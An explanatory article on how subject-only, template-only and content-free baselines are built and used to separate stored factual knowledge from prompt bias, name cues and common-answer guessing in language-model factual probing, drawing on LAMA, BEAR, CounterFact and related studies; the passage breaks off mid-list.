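# Subject-only and template-only baselines for measuring prompt bias in factual recall

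## How can a model answer a factual question correctly without knowing the fact?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to words based on the words around them. It learns those probabilities from very large amounts of text, and it learns facts in the process. If a model puts a high probability on "Paris" after "The capital of France is", it has in some form stored that fact. In factual probing, researchers estimate how many such facts a model has stored by giving it unfinished sentences and comparing its completions with a database.

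A correct completion does not prove that a model knows the fact. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) gives the example "The native language of Jean Marais is". A model may answer "French" because it has stored that fact about Marais, a French actor, because Jean is a typical French name, or because "French" is a likely ending for this sentence whoever the subject is. To distinguish these explanations, researchers run the same model on inputs that omit the subject, the relation, or all content. If the model still answers correctly without the subject, its answer cannot come from knowledge of that subject.

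### Triples, templates and probabilities

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). For each relation they write a template, which is a sentence with a slot for the subject, such as "[X] was born in". Putting "Dante" into the slot gives the full prompt. The full prompt is called a cloze prompt when the model answers by filling a blank or continuing the sentence. This is the most common format, though some tests use ordinary questions. In their survey *Give Me the Facts!*, Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023) counted 44 datasets for factual probing.

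The model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or a piece of one. For "Adolphe Adam died in", the 2018 model BERT-large gives a probability of about 0.6 to "Paris", the correct answer, and about 0.03 to "London", the next most likely token. For "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in", it gives "Rome" a slightly higher probability than "Florence". The correct answer is Florence, so this counts as a failure even though the two probabilities are almost equal.

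The usual measure is top-1 accuracy, also called precision at one (P@1). Write t_r(s) for the template of relation r with subject s filled in, and V for the vocabulary. The model's answer is then

ô = argmax over w in V of P(blank = w | t_r(s)),

and it scores 1 if ô is the object in the database and 0 otherwise. Researchers normally average these scores within each relation and then across relations, so a relation with few facts weighs as much as one with a thousand.

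Masked models such as BERT and left-to-right models such as GPT and Llama handle the blank differently. BERT reads the whole sentence with one token hidden and predicts that token from the words on both sides. GPT and Llama models predict each token only from those before it, and the probability of a text is the product of these token probabilities. The difference matters when the blank is in the middle of a template. In "[X] is ___ citizen", only BERT can use the word "citizen" to predict the blank.

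*BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) works around this difference by scoring complete sentences. It fills in each possible answer, producing sentences such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" and "The capital of Uganda is Thimphu", and takes the sentence with the highest log-likelihood as the model's answer. For a left-to-right model, the log-likelihood is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. For a masked model, *BEAR* approximates it by hiding each token in turn, along with any later pieces of the same word, and summing each token's log probability. The method also handles answers several tokens long.

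### The LAMA benchmark

Most of the early work on these questions used one test set, LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), which Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* They proposed that a model knows a fact if it can predict the missing object in a cloze sentence that expresses it. Later papers mostly use one of LAMA's four parts, T-REx, which holds 34,039 facts from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. The facts cover 41 relations, with at most 1,000 facts each, and each relation has one template, written by hand.

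Every answer in LAMA is a single token, because decoding longer answers requires extra settings that would make the measurement harder to interpret. The models being compared also had different vocabularies, and a larger vocabulary makes it harder to rank the right token first, so Petroni and colleagues restricted all the models to the roughly 21,000 tokens they had in common. The single-token rule can exclude many facts for models that split words differently. Wiland and colleagues calculated that testing RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT, would mean discarding on average 63% of the facts in each relation.

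BERT-base, the smaller BERT model, reached 31.1% on T-REx, and BERT-large reached 32.3%. A conventional system that extracted facts from Wikipedia sentences known to express them, with generous help in matching names to entities, reached 33.8%. Petroni and colleagues read the BERT figures as a lower bound on what the models had stored, because a clumsy template can fail to retrieve a stored fact that a better one might retrieve. They compared this to a database that files a fact under "works-for" and returns nothing to a user who asks for "is-working-for".

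That argument accounts for only one kind of error, in which a template causes a model to miss a fact it has stored. A model can also gain a point by guessing a fact it has not stored, and the accuracy figure does not distinguish between these errors. Petroni and colleagues recognized part of this problem when they warned, about another part of LAMA, that BERT-large's better results did not necessarily come about "for the right reasons".

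### Typed and untyped scoring

LAMA's original scoring lets the model choose from the whole shared vocabulary. *Multilingual LAMA* (Kassner, Dufter and Schütze, 2021) calls this untyped querying and proposes typed querying, in which the model chooses only from candidates of the right kind, such as cities for "[X] was born in". The candidates are all the objects that occur in the relation's own facts.

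Untyped scores measure other things besides knowledge. The multilingual version of BERT tends to complete "[X] was born in" with a year, which is a sensible ending but doesn't show whether the model has stored the city. Grammar also affects the scores. French needs "à Chypre" but "au Mexique" and "en Inde", so one fixed template favours some countries over others. Dufter, Kassner and Schütze (2021), in *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?*, split the task into finding the right type and then ranking the entities within it. In their view, only the ranking calls for much knowledge.

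The choice moves the numbers a good deal. All four rows below are for BERT-base, with no change to the model.

| Facts tested | Scoring | Accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx | untyped | 31.1% | Petroni and colleagues |
| T-REx and Google-RE | untyped | 29.2% | Poerner and colleagues |
| T-REx | typed | 39.6% | Dufter and colleagues |
| T-REx and Google-RE | typed | 38.5% | Kassner and colleagues |

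(Google-RE is a smaller part of LAMA about births and deaths.) A reader comparing the 31.1% in one paper with the 39.6% in another might wrongly conclude that the model had been improved.

Typed scoring prevents methods from earning credit by type guessing, which means producing some city or other without knowing which one is correct, but it also gives every method the answer's type. Dufter and colleagues tested fastText, a much simpler technique that gives each word one fixed vector, by picking the candidate whose vector was nearest to the subject's. This method receives no information about the relation, yet it scored 41.2%, slightly above BERT.

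Accuracy also depends on which candidate answers the model is given. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, tested small English–Persian models on 500 facts, each with one correct answer and four wrong ones. When the wrong answers were drawn at random from the relation, the models could often pick out the one Iranian city on the list just because the subject's name sounded Persian. Accuracy was much lower when all the candidates for an Iranian subject were Iranian cities.

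### The commonest answer

A program that ignored the subject and always named the relation's most frequent object would score 22.0% on T-REx. Petroni and colleagues included this majority baseline in their original results. The four language models they tested other than the two BERTs all scored lower, with Transformer-XL the best of them at 18.3%.

The baseline is that high because some answers are much more common than others. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, found that French is the answer in 60% of the native-language facts. For the relation between a place and its continent, the most common answer is Antarctica, at 72%. Wiland and colleagues traced this to random sampling from Wikidata, which has entries for many small islands off the Antarctic coast.

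Broken down by kind of relation, the comparison is more telling than the overall figures:

| Kind of relation | Example | Majority baseline | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | capital of | 1.8% | 68.0% |
| Many-to-one | place of birth | 23.9% | 32.4% |
| Many-to-many | shares border with | 22.0% | 24.7% |

BERT-base does well on one-to-one relations, where giving the same answer every time is rarely correct, but these relations make up only 937 of the 34,039 facts. On many-to-many relations, BERT-base beats the constant answer by less than three points.

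The difference between 31.1 and 22.0 does not measure the model's knowledge. The baseline takes its most common answers from the test itself, which the model has never seen, and the two may be right about different facts. Still, the skew extends beyond LAMA's sample. When Zhong and colleagues took the most common answers from a separate collection of Wikidata facts, the same strategy scored 17.3% on LAMA. Dufter and colleagues checked more directly by removing all facts whose correct answer was the most common one. BERT-base fell from 39.6% to 35.7% under typed scoring, while fastText rose to 42.5%. So BERT gets some of its score from common answers, but it keeps most of its score when they are removed.

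A cleaner remedy is a balanced test set, in which every answer to a given relation is correct equally often. BEAR, the test set by Wiland and colleagues, is balanced this way, and random choice scores 4.7% on it. BERT-base reached 18.4% and BERT-large 19.9%. Llama-2-13B, a left-to-right model from 2023 with about forty times as many parameters as BERT-large, reached 66.9%. A model that gave the same answer for every subject of a relation could not score that high. The subjects' names might still help a model a little. BEAR leaves out subjects such as "Apple Watch", whose maker is in the name, but its filter matches strings, so it would not catch the link between "Jean" and "French".

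### Three routes to a right answer

A model can answer correctly from memory, which is what probing is meant to measure. Its training text contained the fact, and the model reproduces it for the given subject and relation.

A name cue is information in the spelling of the subject's name that makes the answer easier to guess. Poerner and colleagues compared BERT to a quiz contestant who correctly says that Jean Marais's native language is French, then says that the French actor Daniel Ceccaldi's is Italian. BERT-base gave the same two answers. The contestant scores 50% but may have guessed both answers from the names without knowing either fact.

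The remaining way for a model to answer correctly without knowing the fact is to rely on the template. Even without seeing the subject, a model gives some answers higher probabilities than others. These probabilities are its answer prior, and the part that comes from the template's wording is prompt bias. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that completes "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because "was born in" often precedes "London" in its training text. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) isolated this preference by hiding both the subject and the answer, and found that it strongly predicted BERT-large's answers when the subject was included.

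All three routes lead to "French" for Jean Marais, so that answer alone doesn't show which one the model used. The same problem affects research on where models store facts, which often uses the CounterFact dataset and assumes that a correct completion is a recalled one. Saynova and colleagues inspected the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL, a left-to-right model from 2019, completes correctly. They judged that 510 of these completions likely rest on cues of this sort, and that 365 concern subjects too obscure for the model to have plausibly memorised the fact.

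### Where partial-input baselines come from

Researchers had already tested systems on part of their input in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a classifier that never saw the premise, which should make the task impossible. It beat the majority baseline on six of ten datasets, and on the largest, SNLI, it scored 69.0% against the baseline's 34.3%. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, got 67.0% on SNLI with a simpler classifier and traced the result to habits of the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses, such as using "nobody" or "no" to make a contradiction. One of the best full systems of the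 time scored 93.4% on the test examples this classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. Poliak and colleagues credited earlier work on a story-completion test, where a classifier had reached the best known result using the style of the endings and not the story. In factual probing, the subject is withheld instead of the premise. The inference classifiers learned their shortcuts from thousands of labelled examples of the test, whereas a model completing "[X] was born in" with the subject missing has usually had no training on the test, so any preference it shows was already there.

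## How are inputs without the subject, without the relation or without any content built?

To build the baselines, researchers delete or replace parts of a full prompt such as "Dante was born in" and check how much probability the model still gives "Florence". The full prompt measures P(o | s, r), the probability of object o given subject s and relation r. Removing the subject gives an estimate of P(o | r), the probability of o when the subject could be anyone. Removing the relation gives an estimate of P(o | s), the probability of o when the relation could be anything, and removing both gives an estimate of P(o).

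A model accepts only text, and no text means "anyone" or "any relation", so researchers have to pick a stand-in. Every stand-in somewhat affects the model's output. The table gives possible inputs for the fact (Dante, born in, Florence). [MASK] is the token that marks a hidden word for BERT.

| Input | Masked model (BERT) | Left-to-right model (GPT, Llama) | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | Dante was born in [MASK]. | Dante was born in | P(o given s and r) |
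| Template-only, placeholder | [MASK] was born in [MASK]. | N/A was born in | P(o given r) |
| Template-only, average | Mozart was born in [MASK]. Newton was born in [MASK]. (and so on) | Mozart was born in / Newton was born in (and so on) | P(o given r) |
| Subject-only | Dante is a common name in the following city: [MASK]. | Dante is a common name in the following city: | P(o given s) |
| Content-free | N/A. It is [MASK]. | Question: N/A Answer: | P(o) |

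### Replacing the subject

The simplest template-only input masks the subject as well as the answer. Cao and colleagues gave BERT-large "[MASK] was born in [MASK]" and recorded the probabilities at the second mask. If "London" scores higher than "Florence" there, the cause may be the phrase "was born in", the greater frequency of "London" in the training text, or the odd sentence that the masks create. It cannot be anything about Dante, since the input doesn't name him.

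That last possibility is hard to rule out. Two of the five tokens are masks, a much larger share than in BERT's training text. Each mask stands for one token, so the first could be "Dante" or "He" but not "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti". The probabilities at the second mask may therefore be those for a sentence whose subject is a pronoun or a one-word name.

*Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) replaces the subject with [MASK] for BERT and RoBERTa, and with "N/A" for Llama 2 7B, which has no mask token. The paper also mentions the empty string, which would leave only the fragment "was born in".

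Left-to-right models also need the blank at the end. For Llama 2, Xu and colleagues changed "[X] plays in ___ position" to "[X] plays in the position of ___". The template-only input then differs from BERT's, so a difference in measured bias between the two models could come from the rewording. *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapted older templates by deleting whatever followed the blank. Deleting "position" from the original template here would leave "[X] plays in", which could just as well continue with a city or a year.

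When an answer has several tokens, the template-only input must also be updated as the model generates them. Suppose Llama 2 splits "Florence" into "Flor" and "ence". Once the model has produced "Flor", Xu and colleagues add it to the template-only input as well, making it "N/A was born in Flor". The baseline then accounts for the fact that almost any subject would lead to "ence" at this point. If the input stayed at "N/A was born in", the prediction of "ence" would be attributed to the name Dante when it follows from spelling.

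Replacing the subject with a generic word makes a more natural sentence than using a mask or "N/A". Saynova and colleagues use "He" and "She" for relations about people, "It" for a work's country of origin, "It" and "The organisation" for the place where a group or company formed, and "It" and "The city" for capitals. They then correct the capitalisation and grammar. For Dante, this gives "He was born in" and "She was born in".

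These words carry information too, though. "He" limits the subject to men, so if the training text places men's and women's births in different cities, "he" and "she" will give different priors. A pronoun also normally refers to someone already named, and here there is no earlier text. "The city" gives the subject's type, which "N/A" does not. This can help, because a model often needs the type to determine what sort of answer fits.

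### When removing the subject changes the question

Saynova and colleagues had this problem with the relation between an organisation and the place where it was formed. The templates for this relation include "[X] originated in", "[X] was founded in" and "[X] started in", all of which can be completed with either a place or a date. With a generic subject, GPT-2 XL mostly completed them with years. With the invented name "Oasis of Prejudice", it consistently gave London as the place. The test for prompt bias compared this answer with the template-only completions, which were mostly years, and so did not flag it. The template may still have favoured London over other cities, but the test could not detect that.

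Including a real subject does not always determine the type of answer either. Dong and colleagues found that the ten most likely completions of "[X] was born in" were mostly dates and months, even with the subject filled in. In another experiment, they gave GPT-2 XL three paraphrased templates per relation with the subjects removed. The five most likely completions included usable answers for only 14 of the 41 relations.

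The problem is milder in BERT. Its template-only answers usually resemble its answers to full prompts, but Cao and colleagues found that the resemblance was weak for a minority of relations. They attributed this mainly to the subject, which indicates the type of answer needed. A low correlation between the two sets of answers could therefore mean that the model has stored facts about the subjects, or only that it uses them to infer the type of answer, such as a city.

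Typed scoring excludes the years by allowing only cities as candidates. If the model assigns 90% of the probability to years and 10% to cities after "N/A was born in", a researcher can rescale the city probabilities so that they sum to one. Xu and colleagues measure bias over such candidate lists. The result is usable, but it describes the model's preference among cities in a sentence that the model would normally finish with a year. That preference may differ once a person's name has made a city more likely.

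### Averaging over real subjects

The alternative to a placeholder is to put many real subjects into the template. By the law of total probability,

P(o | r) = Σ over s of P(s | r) × P(o | s, r),

so the answer's probability without a known subject is its average probability over all the subjects there could be. With K sampled subjects, each given equal weight, the estimate is

P(o | r) ≈ (1/K) × [P(o | t_r(s₁)) + … + P(o | t_r(s_K))],

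where t_r(s) is again the full prompt for s. Dong and colleagues define their baseline this way. To test whether a model knows that Shakespeare was a playwright, they compare its probability for "playwright" with the average over prompts such as "Dante worked as a" and "Thomas Edison worked as a".

A placeholder replaces this sum with one term, P(o | t_r("N/A")), which estimates it from a single sample whose subject is not a person. *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models* (2023) likewise defines the prior as the average prediction over all relevant inputs. It estimates this average from real, unlabelled examples and treats the use of "N/A" as a special case with a handwritten sample.

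Averaging avoids several of the difficulties above, because the sentences are ordinary, the subjects have the right type and nobody has to choose between "He" and "She". But the model may have learned facts about the sampled subjects, and those facts affect the baseline. In an invented example, a model gives "Florence" a probability of 0.01 for Mozart, 0.01 for Newton, 0.02 for Chopin and 0.60 for Machiavelli, who was born there. The average is 0.16, but without Machiavelli it is about 0.013. Most of the higher figure therefore reflects a fact about Machiavelli rather than the effect of the words "was born in".

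The same thing happens on a larger scale when some answers are common. Because French is the answer to 60% of LAMA's native-language facts, a model that knew them all with certainty would give "French" an average probability of 0.6, even if the template had no influence. A researcher who treated that average as prompt bias would penalise the model for correct answers. Drawing the subjects from a balanced test set removes this effect for a model that knows every fact, but some of it will remain for a model that knows the common answers better than the rare ones.

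The sample should also exclude the subject under test. If Dante is one of the K people, the average is at least 1/K of the probability from the full prompt. With four people, "Florence" would appear at most four times as likely for Dante as for people in general, however high its probability from the full prompt.

Dong and colleagues sample four by default (K = 4) to limit how many times they run each model. When they varied K on GPT-2 XL, scores from samples smaller than four correlated only weakly with human judgements of the model's knowledge. Scores from larger samples agreed better with those judgements and varied less between sets of prompts.

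### Removing the relation

A subject-only input keeps "Dante" and drops "was born in". The bare name is a poor test because a left-to-right model will predict whatever tends to follow it, such as "Alighieri" or a verb, and give "Florence" very little probability. A researcher can still rank the cities against each other, but only at a position where no city is likely.

Saynova and colleagues instead use a prompt about the name, adapted from Poerner and colleagues: "[X] is a common name in the following city:", with a second version for countries. The prompt specifies the type of answer without mentioning birth. It is meant to detect name cues, and it does so fairly well for unknown people. With Dante, however, a model might answer "Florence" because the name sounds Italian or because it has stored facts about the poet, and the prompt cannot separate the two. GPT-2 XL cannot have stored a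 biography of "Serok Nuvrome", a name that Saynova and colleagues generated, so when it predicts that he is a citizen of Ukraine, the name is a much more likely explanation.

The question also works only for people. Asking whether a town is "a common name" in some country makes little sense, so Saynova and colleagues could not use the test on "[X] is the capital of". They examined 1,771 cases in which GPT-2 XL answered consistently about an invented subject and none of their tests detected a cue. More than half (938) came from this relation. They suspect that town names resemble other names in the same country, which would be a name cue that the question cannot detect.

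A third construction averages over relations, just as the template-only average runs over subjects:

P(o | s) ≈ (1/K) × [P(o | t_r₁(s)) + … + P(o | t_r_K(s))].

For Dante, the prompts might be "Dante died in", "Dante worked as a" and "Dante married". Dong and colleagues define P(o | s) as an average over such prompts, but the formula they then derive uses only the subject's names, such as "Shakespeare" and "Swan of Avon", with no relation in the text.

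This average depends heavily on which relations are sampled. "Florence", or any other city, is a sensible ending for "Dante died in" but not for "Dante worked as a". If most of the sampled relations take something other than a city, the average will be close to zero for all cities. The full prompt will then score far above it for whichever city the model favours, so the model gets credit for guessing that the answer is a city. Sampling only relations that take a city would be stricter, but Dante is connected to Florence in several ways, so the baseline would then include more real knowledge about him.

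Results from Dong and colleagues are consistent with this. They calculated one score from how much the relation raises the probability of the right answer and another from how much the subject does. The relation score was higher for all 20 models they tested. For LLaMA-7B, the relation score was 44.67 and the subject score was 5.30. Naming the relation tells the model what to look up and what type of answer to give. When the prompt already states the relation, naming the subject mostly helps the model choose among answers of that type.

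Inputs with only the subject or only the relation are not entirely artificial for a model, because some of what it computes for the full prompt depends on only one of the two. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that some attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, promote attributes of the subject whatever relation the prompt states. Other heads promote many different cities when the prompt is about capitals, whatever the subject.

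### Removing both

Content-free inputs are easier to build from questions than from cloze prompts, because little remains of a cloze prompt without its subject and relation. For example, "Question: Where was Dante born? Answer:" becomes "Question: N/A Answer:". For a masked model, a meaningless text can precede a short answer sentence such as "It is [MASK]." *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models* (2024) generates many such texts and uses BERT-large to select the ones that the answer sentence follows most naturally.

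Terms vary between papers. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) calls a prompt "content-free" when a meaningless token replaces only the subject. A prompt such as "N/A was born in" still contains the relation, so it is a template-only input.

A true content-free input measures preferences unrelated to birth or to Dante. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) sorted such preferences by origin in text classification, where the model picks from a short list of labels. The model favours some labels in any context, possibly because they are common words in the training text. The format of the rest of the prompt and any worked examples in it also influence the choice. In *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023), which estimated the prior by averaging over sampled inputs, GPT-2 XL favoured the label "positive" on average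 unless every example in the prompt was negative. A factual prompt that opens with the example "Obama was born in Hawaii" has the same problem, and the example remains when "N/A" replaces the question about Dante.

Template-only probabilities also reflect these general preferences. If "London" gets a high probability after "N/A was born in", the reason may be the template or that "London" is a common word. A researcher can isolate prompt bias by comparing the template-only probability with the content-free one. Comparing several templates for the same relation also helps. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* did this for the relation "instance of", replacing the subject with "N/A", an empty string and "?" in turn and averaging the three results. The answer "science" had an average probability of 8.30% over all the templates but 52.79% for "[Y] contains [X] as one of its elements".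 The relation is the same and there is no subject, so the template's wording must account for the difference.

### How much does the placeholder matter?

The most direct comparisons come from text classification. Fei and colleagues tested GPT-J, a left-to-right model with 6 billion parameters, on a dataset of tweets in which about half are hateful. To estimate the model's prior over the labels "hate" and "neutral", they replaced the tweet with random words. The model showed no preference when these were random English words, but when they were drawn from the tweets in the dataset, it gave probabilities of 0.95 for "hate" and 0.05 for "neutral".

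They measure the disagreement between the two estimates as

distance = ½ × Σ over labels y of |P(y | random English words) − P(y | random words from the dataset)|,

which is 0 when the estimates agree and 1 when they have nothing in common. If "no preference" means 0.5 for each label, the distance for the tweets is 0.45.

Replacing the content-free input "N/A" with a single random English word improved GPT-J's overall results after correction, and longer random strings improved them further. On sentiment tasks, a correction based on "N/A" pushed the model towards "positive". On three tweet datasets with no worked examples, GPT-J's average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs up to 100, was 56.0 without any correction. It fell to 30.9 with a correction based on "N/A" and rose to 65.9 with one based on words from the dataset.

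*Batch Calibration* (2023) gives an example from a task where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the sentence and the question, the two match exactly. Although "N/A" has no content, this match makes the model lean towards "entailment", the label for a sentence that contains the answer.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to facts. A tweet is a long text with its own vocabulary, while the missing part of "[X] was born in" is only a name, so a placeholder is likely to distort the input less. But a factual probe chooses among hundreds of cities and a classifier among a handful of labels, so small distortions have more chances to change the ranking. The closest counterpart to words drawn from the tweets would be the names of other people, which is a reason to average over real subjects. *Knowledgeable In-Context Tuning* (2023) does this for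 question answering by estimating the prior of each possible answer from a set of real training questions instead of from "N/A".

Xu and colleagues concede that masking the subject "may be suboptimal" for estimating prompt bias, and they call for other strategies. They used one placeholder per model, so they did not measure how much the estimates would change with another. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* averages over three placeholders, which makes the estimate less dependent on any one of them but hides how much the results differ between them. Averaging would not correct a fault that all three share, such as giving the model no sign that the subject is a person.

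## How is knowledge scored against these baselines?

Running a model on full prompts, template-only inputs and subject-only inputs gives three answers to every question. Researchers can count how often each type of input produces the right answer, or compare the probabilities the model gave to the correct object. Counting is simpler, and an invented test of ten people's native languages can show what the different counts measure.

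| Person | Native language | Template-only | Subject-only | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | French | right | right | right |
| 5 | French | right | wrong | right |
| 6 | French | right | wrong | wrong |
| 7–8 | Italian | wrong | right | right |
| 9 | Dutch | wrong | right | wrong |
| 10 | Dutch | wrong | wrong | right |

Without a subject, the model always answers "French". Given only the names, it gets seven people right. It misses persons 5, 6 and 10, whose names suggest a different language from the one they grew up with.

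### Subtraction, overlap and filtering

Raw accuracy on the full prompts is 80%. This is how often the model would be right if someone used it to look up these ten people, whatever the reason for its answers.

The full prompt scores 80% and the template-only input scores 60%, so naming the person improves accuracy by 20 points. This is a net figure, because naming the person corrects the answers for persons 7, 8 and 10 but makes the answer for person 6 wrong. A model that gained two correct answers and lost none would also improve by 20 points. The subject-only input scores 70%, so stating the relation gives a net improvement of 10 points.

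The result of subtraction also depends on how common the favoured answer is. Six of the ten people speak French, so even a model that answered correctly for all ten could gain only 40 points over the template. With equal numbers of French, Italian and Dutch speakers, a perfect model would gain 67 points. One remedy is to divide the gain by the largest possible gain, which gives 20/40, or 50%, for the original ten people.

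Overlap is the number of right answers that the model also gives on a reduced input. Of the eight right answers in the example, five match the template-only answer, six match the subject-only answer, and only person 10's matches neither. Saynova and colleagues found their 510 suspect CounterFact completions this way, flagging 335 because of the template, 155 because of the name and 20 because of both.

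They used a looser matching rule than the one in the example, flagging an answer if it was anywhere among the ten most likely completions of the reduced input. On the ten-person test, that rule would probably flag all eight right answers, since French, Italian and Dutch could easily all be among a model's ten most likely languages. An overlap figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the matching rule.

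Filtering removes the items that a baseline gets right and scores the model on the rest. The template-only baseline gets persons 7 to 10 wrong, and the full prompt gets three of them right, so accuracy on these items is 75%. This is how often the model is right when the template's top answer is wrong, so answering "French" cannot raise it. It is higher than the 50% from rescaling because the filter removes person 6, whom the model gets wrong once the name is added. Filtering by both baselines leaves only person 10, and accuracy rises to 100%.

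### Why strict filters leave too few items

A score of 100% on one person is almost uninformative, because the exact 95% confidence interval for one right answer out of one runs from 2.5% to 100%. Even for three out of four, it runs from 19% to 99%.

Real test sets are much larger, but filters can remove many of their facts. Poerner and colleagues deleted a fact if BERT ranked the correct answer among its top three guesses for either part of the person's name. This removed 58% of the native-language facts, 56% of the nationality facts and 63% of the language-used facts.

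Saynova and colleagues wanted a set of answers that almost certainly came from memory. Each answer had to be correct and appear among the model's top three for at least five paraphrased templates. It also had to pass the filters for the template, the name and any text shared between subject and answer, and the subject's Wikipedia page had to have more than 1,000 views. They started from seven LAMA relations with up to 1,000 facts each, of which 191 facts remained for GPT-2 XL, 580 for Llama 2 7B and 601 for Llama 2 13B.

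A filter sometimes removes only a small share of a test because most of the test was too hard for the model anyway. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied questions that combine two facts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They dropped a question if the model also answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is", which leaves out the song, or to "The spouse of Imagine is", which leaves out a relation. This removed only 10% to 14% of their 82,020 questions, depending on the model, but the model could not answer many of those that remained. Their main analysis used only questions where the model got both the whole question and its first step right, with at most 100 for each type of linking entity, which left between 172 and 656 per model.

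The items that survive filtering are also unusual. Person 10 is a Dutch speaker whose name suggests another language, and a model may do worse on such people because the name can lead it to a wrong answer even when it has stored the right one. Accuracy on the filtered set could then understate what the model knows about everyone else. Each model also has its own baselines and therefore its own filtered set, so if two models score 70% and 75% after filtering, the difference may come from the questions they were scored on.

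### Does a match mean that the model guessed?

Filters remove every item on which the full prompt and a baseline give the same answer, but agreement does not prove that the model guessed, because it may know the fact and also favour that answer. A model that knew all ten people's native languages could still answer "French" when the subject is missing, since it has to answer something. Its six correct answers of "French" would then match the template-only baseline, and a filter would remove them even though the model knows those facts.

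With some assumptions, one can estimate how many matches come from knowledge. Suppose that the model knows a share k of the facts, whatever the language, and says "French" with probability g when it does not know. It is then right about French speakers with probability k + (1 − k)g, and the share of those right answers that comes from knowledge is

k / (k + (1 − k)g).

If k is the 75% accuracy on persons 7 to 10 and g is 1, the result is 0.75, so three quarters of the matching answers would be known facts. This estimate of k is weak because the model may have based its answers for persons 7 and 8 on their names, and it may have learned more about French speakers than about Italian and Dutch ones.

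Poerner and colleagues, explaining their filter, wrote only that a correct answer is "insufficient evidence" that the model knows the fact when the name suggests that answer. Cao and colleagues went further, describing BERT's behaviour as "guided guessing", in which the template largely determines the answer and the subject shifts it moderately. Their evidence was stronger than an overlap count, because a model that knew the facts would not keep producing the answers that the template alone makes most likely when tested on a balanced set. Still, a correlation over a whole relation cannot show whether the model guessed for any one person.

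The most direct test comes from natural language inference, where a classifier that sees only the hypothesis often finds the right label. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, checked whether a model that sees both the premise and the hypothesis relies on the same shortcut. They took examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". The original premise contradicted it by having the girl walk an ox in a green field, and the new premise had her riding the ox through the Sahara.

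A model that read only the hypothesis would have kept its old answer and failed. Srikanth and Rudinger wrote 600 such examples, half from SNLI and half from a related task. Their RoBERTa model got between 75% and 90% right for seven of the eight kinds of label change, and 42% for the change from "neutral" to "entailment". So the model used the context on most of these examples, even though the shortcut had been enough for the original answer. They concluded that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning that a model might be ignoring the rest of the input, but not proof.

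This evidence applies only partly to factual recall. The inference model had trained on hundreds of thousands of full examples, and the premise always contained the information it needed. In a factual prompt, the name "Jean Marais" helps only if the model has stored something about him. In both tasks, however, a model's output on part of an input does not determine its output on the whole input.

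A further problem with comparing the two answers is that a partial input is unlike the text the model normally handles, as Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. If the answer changes when part of the input is removed, the model may have needed that part, or it may be reacting to an odd sentence. Elazar and colleagues suggest replacing the part with its counterpart from another example. For natural language inference, they swap in a random premise, which nearly always makes "neutral" the correct label, and count how often the model drops its earlier answer of "entailment" or "contradiction". Accuracy can't replace this test, because when they gave GPT-3 more worked examples, its accuracy rose but it changed its answer less often after a swap.

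One way to check a factual probe for template bias is to replace the person with someone whose correct answer is different. If the model answers "French" for one person and "Italian" for another in the same sentence, the template alone cannot explain both answers. But the swap also changes the name, so it cannot separate recall of the fact from a guess based on the name.

Passing the filters doesn't prove knowledge either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes shortcuts that are visible only in the full input. In SNLI, for example, when the premise mentions a camera and the hypothesis is about a child crying, the label tends to be "contradiction", because children usually smile in photographs. A hypothesis-only model misses this pattern, but a model that sees both sentences can exploit it without understanding either one.

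Factual probes have similar gaps. GPT-2 XL connected "Nina Schopenhauer", a made-up person, with philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer, and the filters that Saynova and colleagues used did not catch it. The researchers also give a rough measure of how much the filters miss. GPT-2 XL gave about 365 correct CounterFact answers about subjects that, judging by page views, were too obscure for it to have plausibly memorised, and the filters flagged 172 of them. The rest probably include lucky guesses and undetected cues, unless page views are a poor guide to what the model has stored.

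### Is a lucky guess knowledge?

Even if a researcher could establish that a model guessed, whether its answer should count as knowledge would depend on how knowledge is defined. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) took five definitions from philosophy and worked out what each would require of a model.

Several of them exclude lucky guesses, for different reasons:

- Crispin Sartwell defines knowledge as true belief, but holds that a guess is not a belief, because a belief has to fit into a system of other beliefs. For a model, Fierro and colleagues take this to mean high confidence in the fact and in everything that follows from it, and no confidence in anything that contradicts it.
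- Robert Nozick, as they present him, requires a justification, which a guess lacks.
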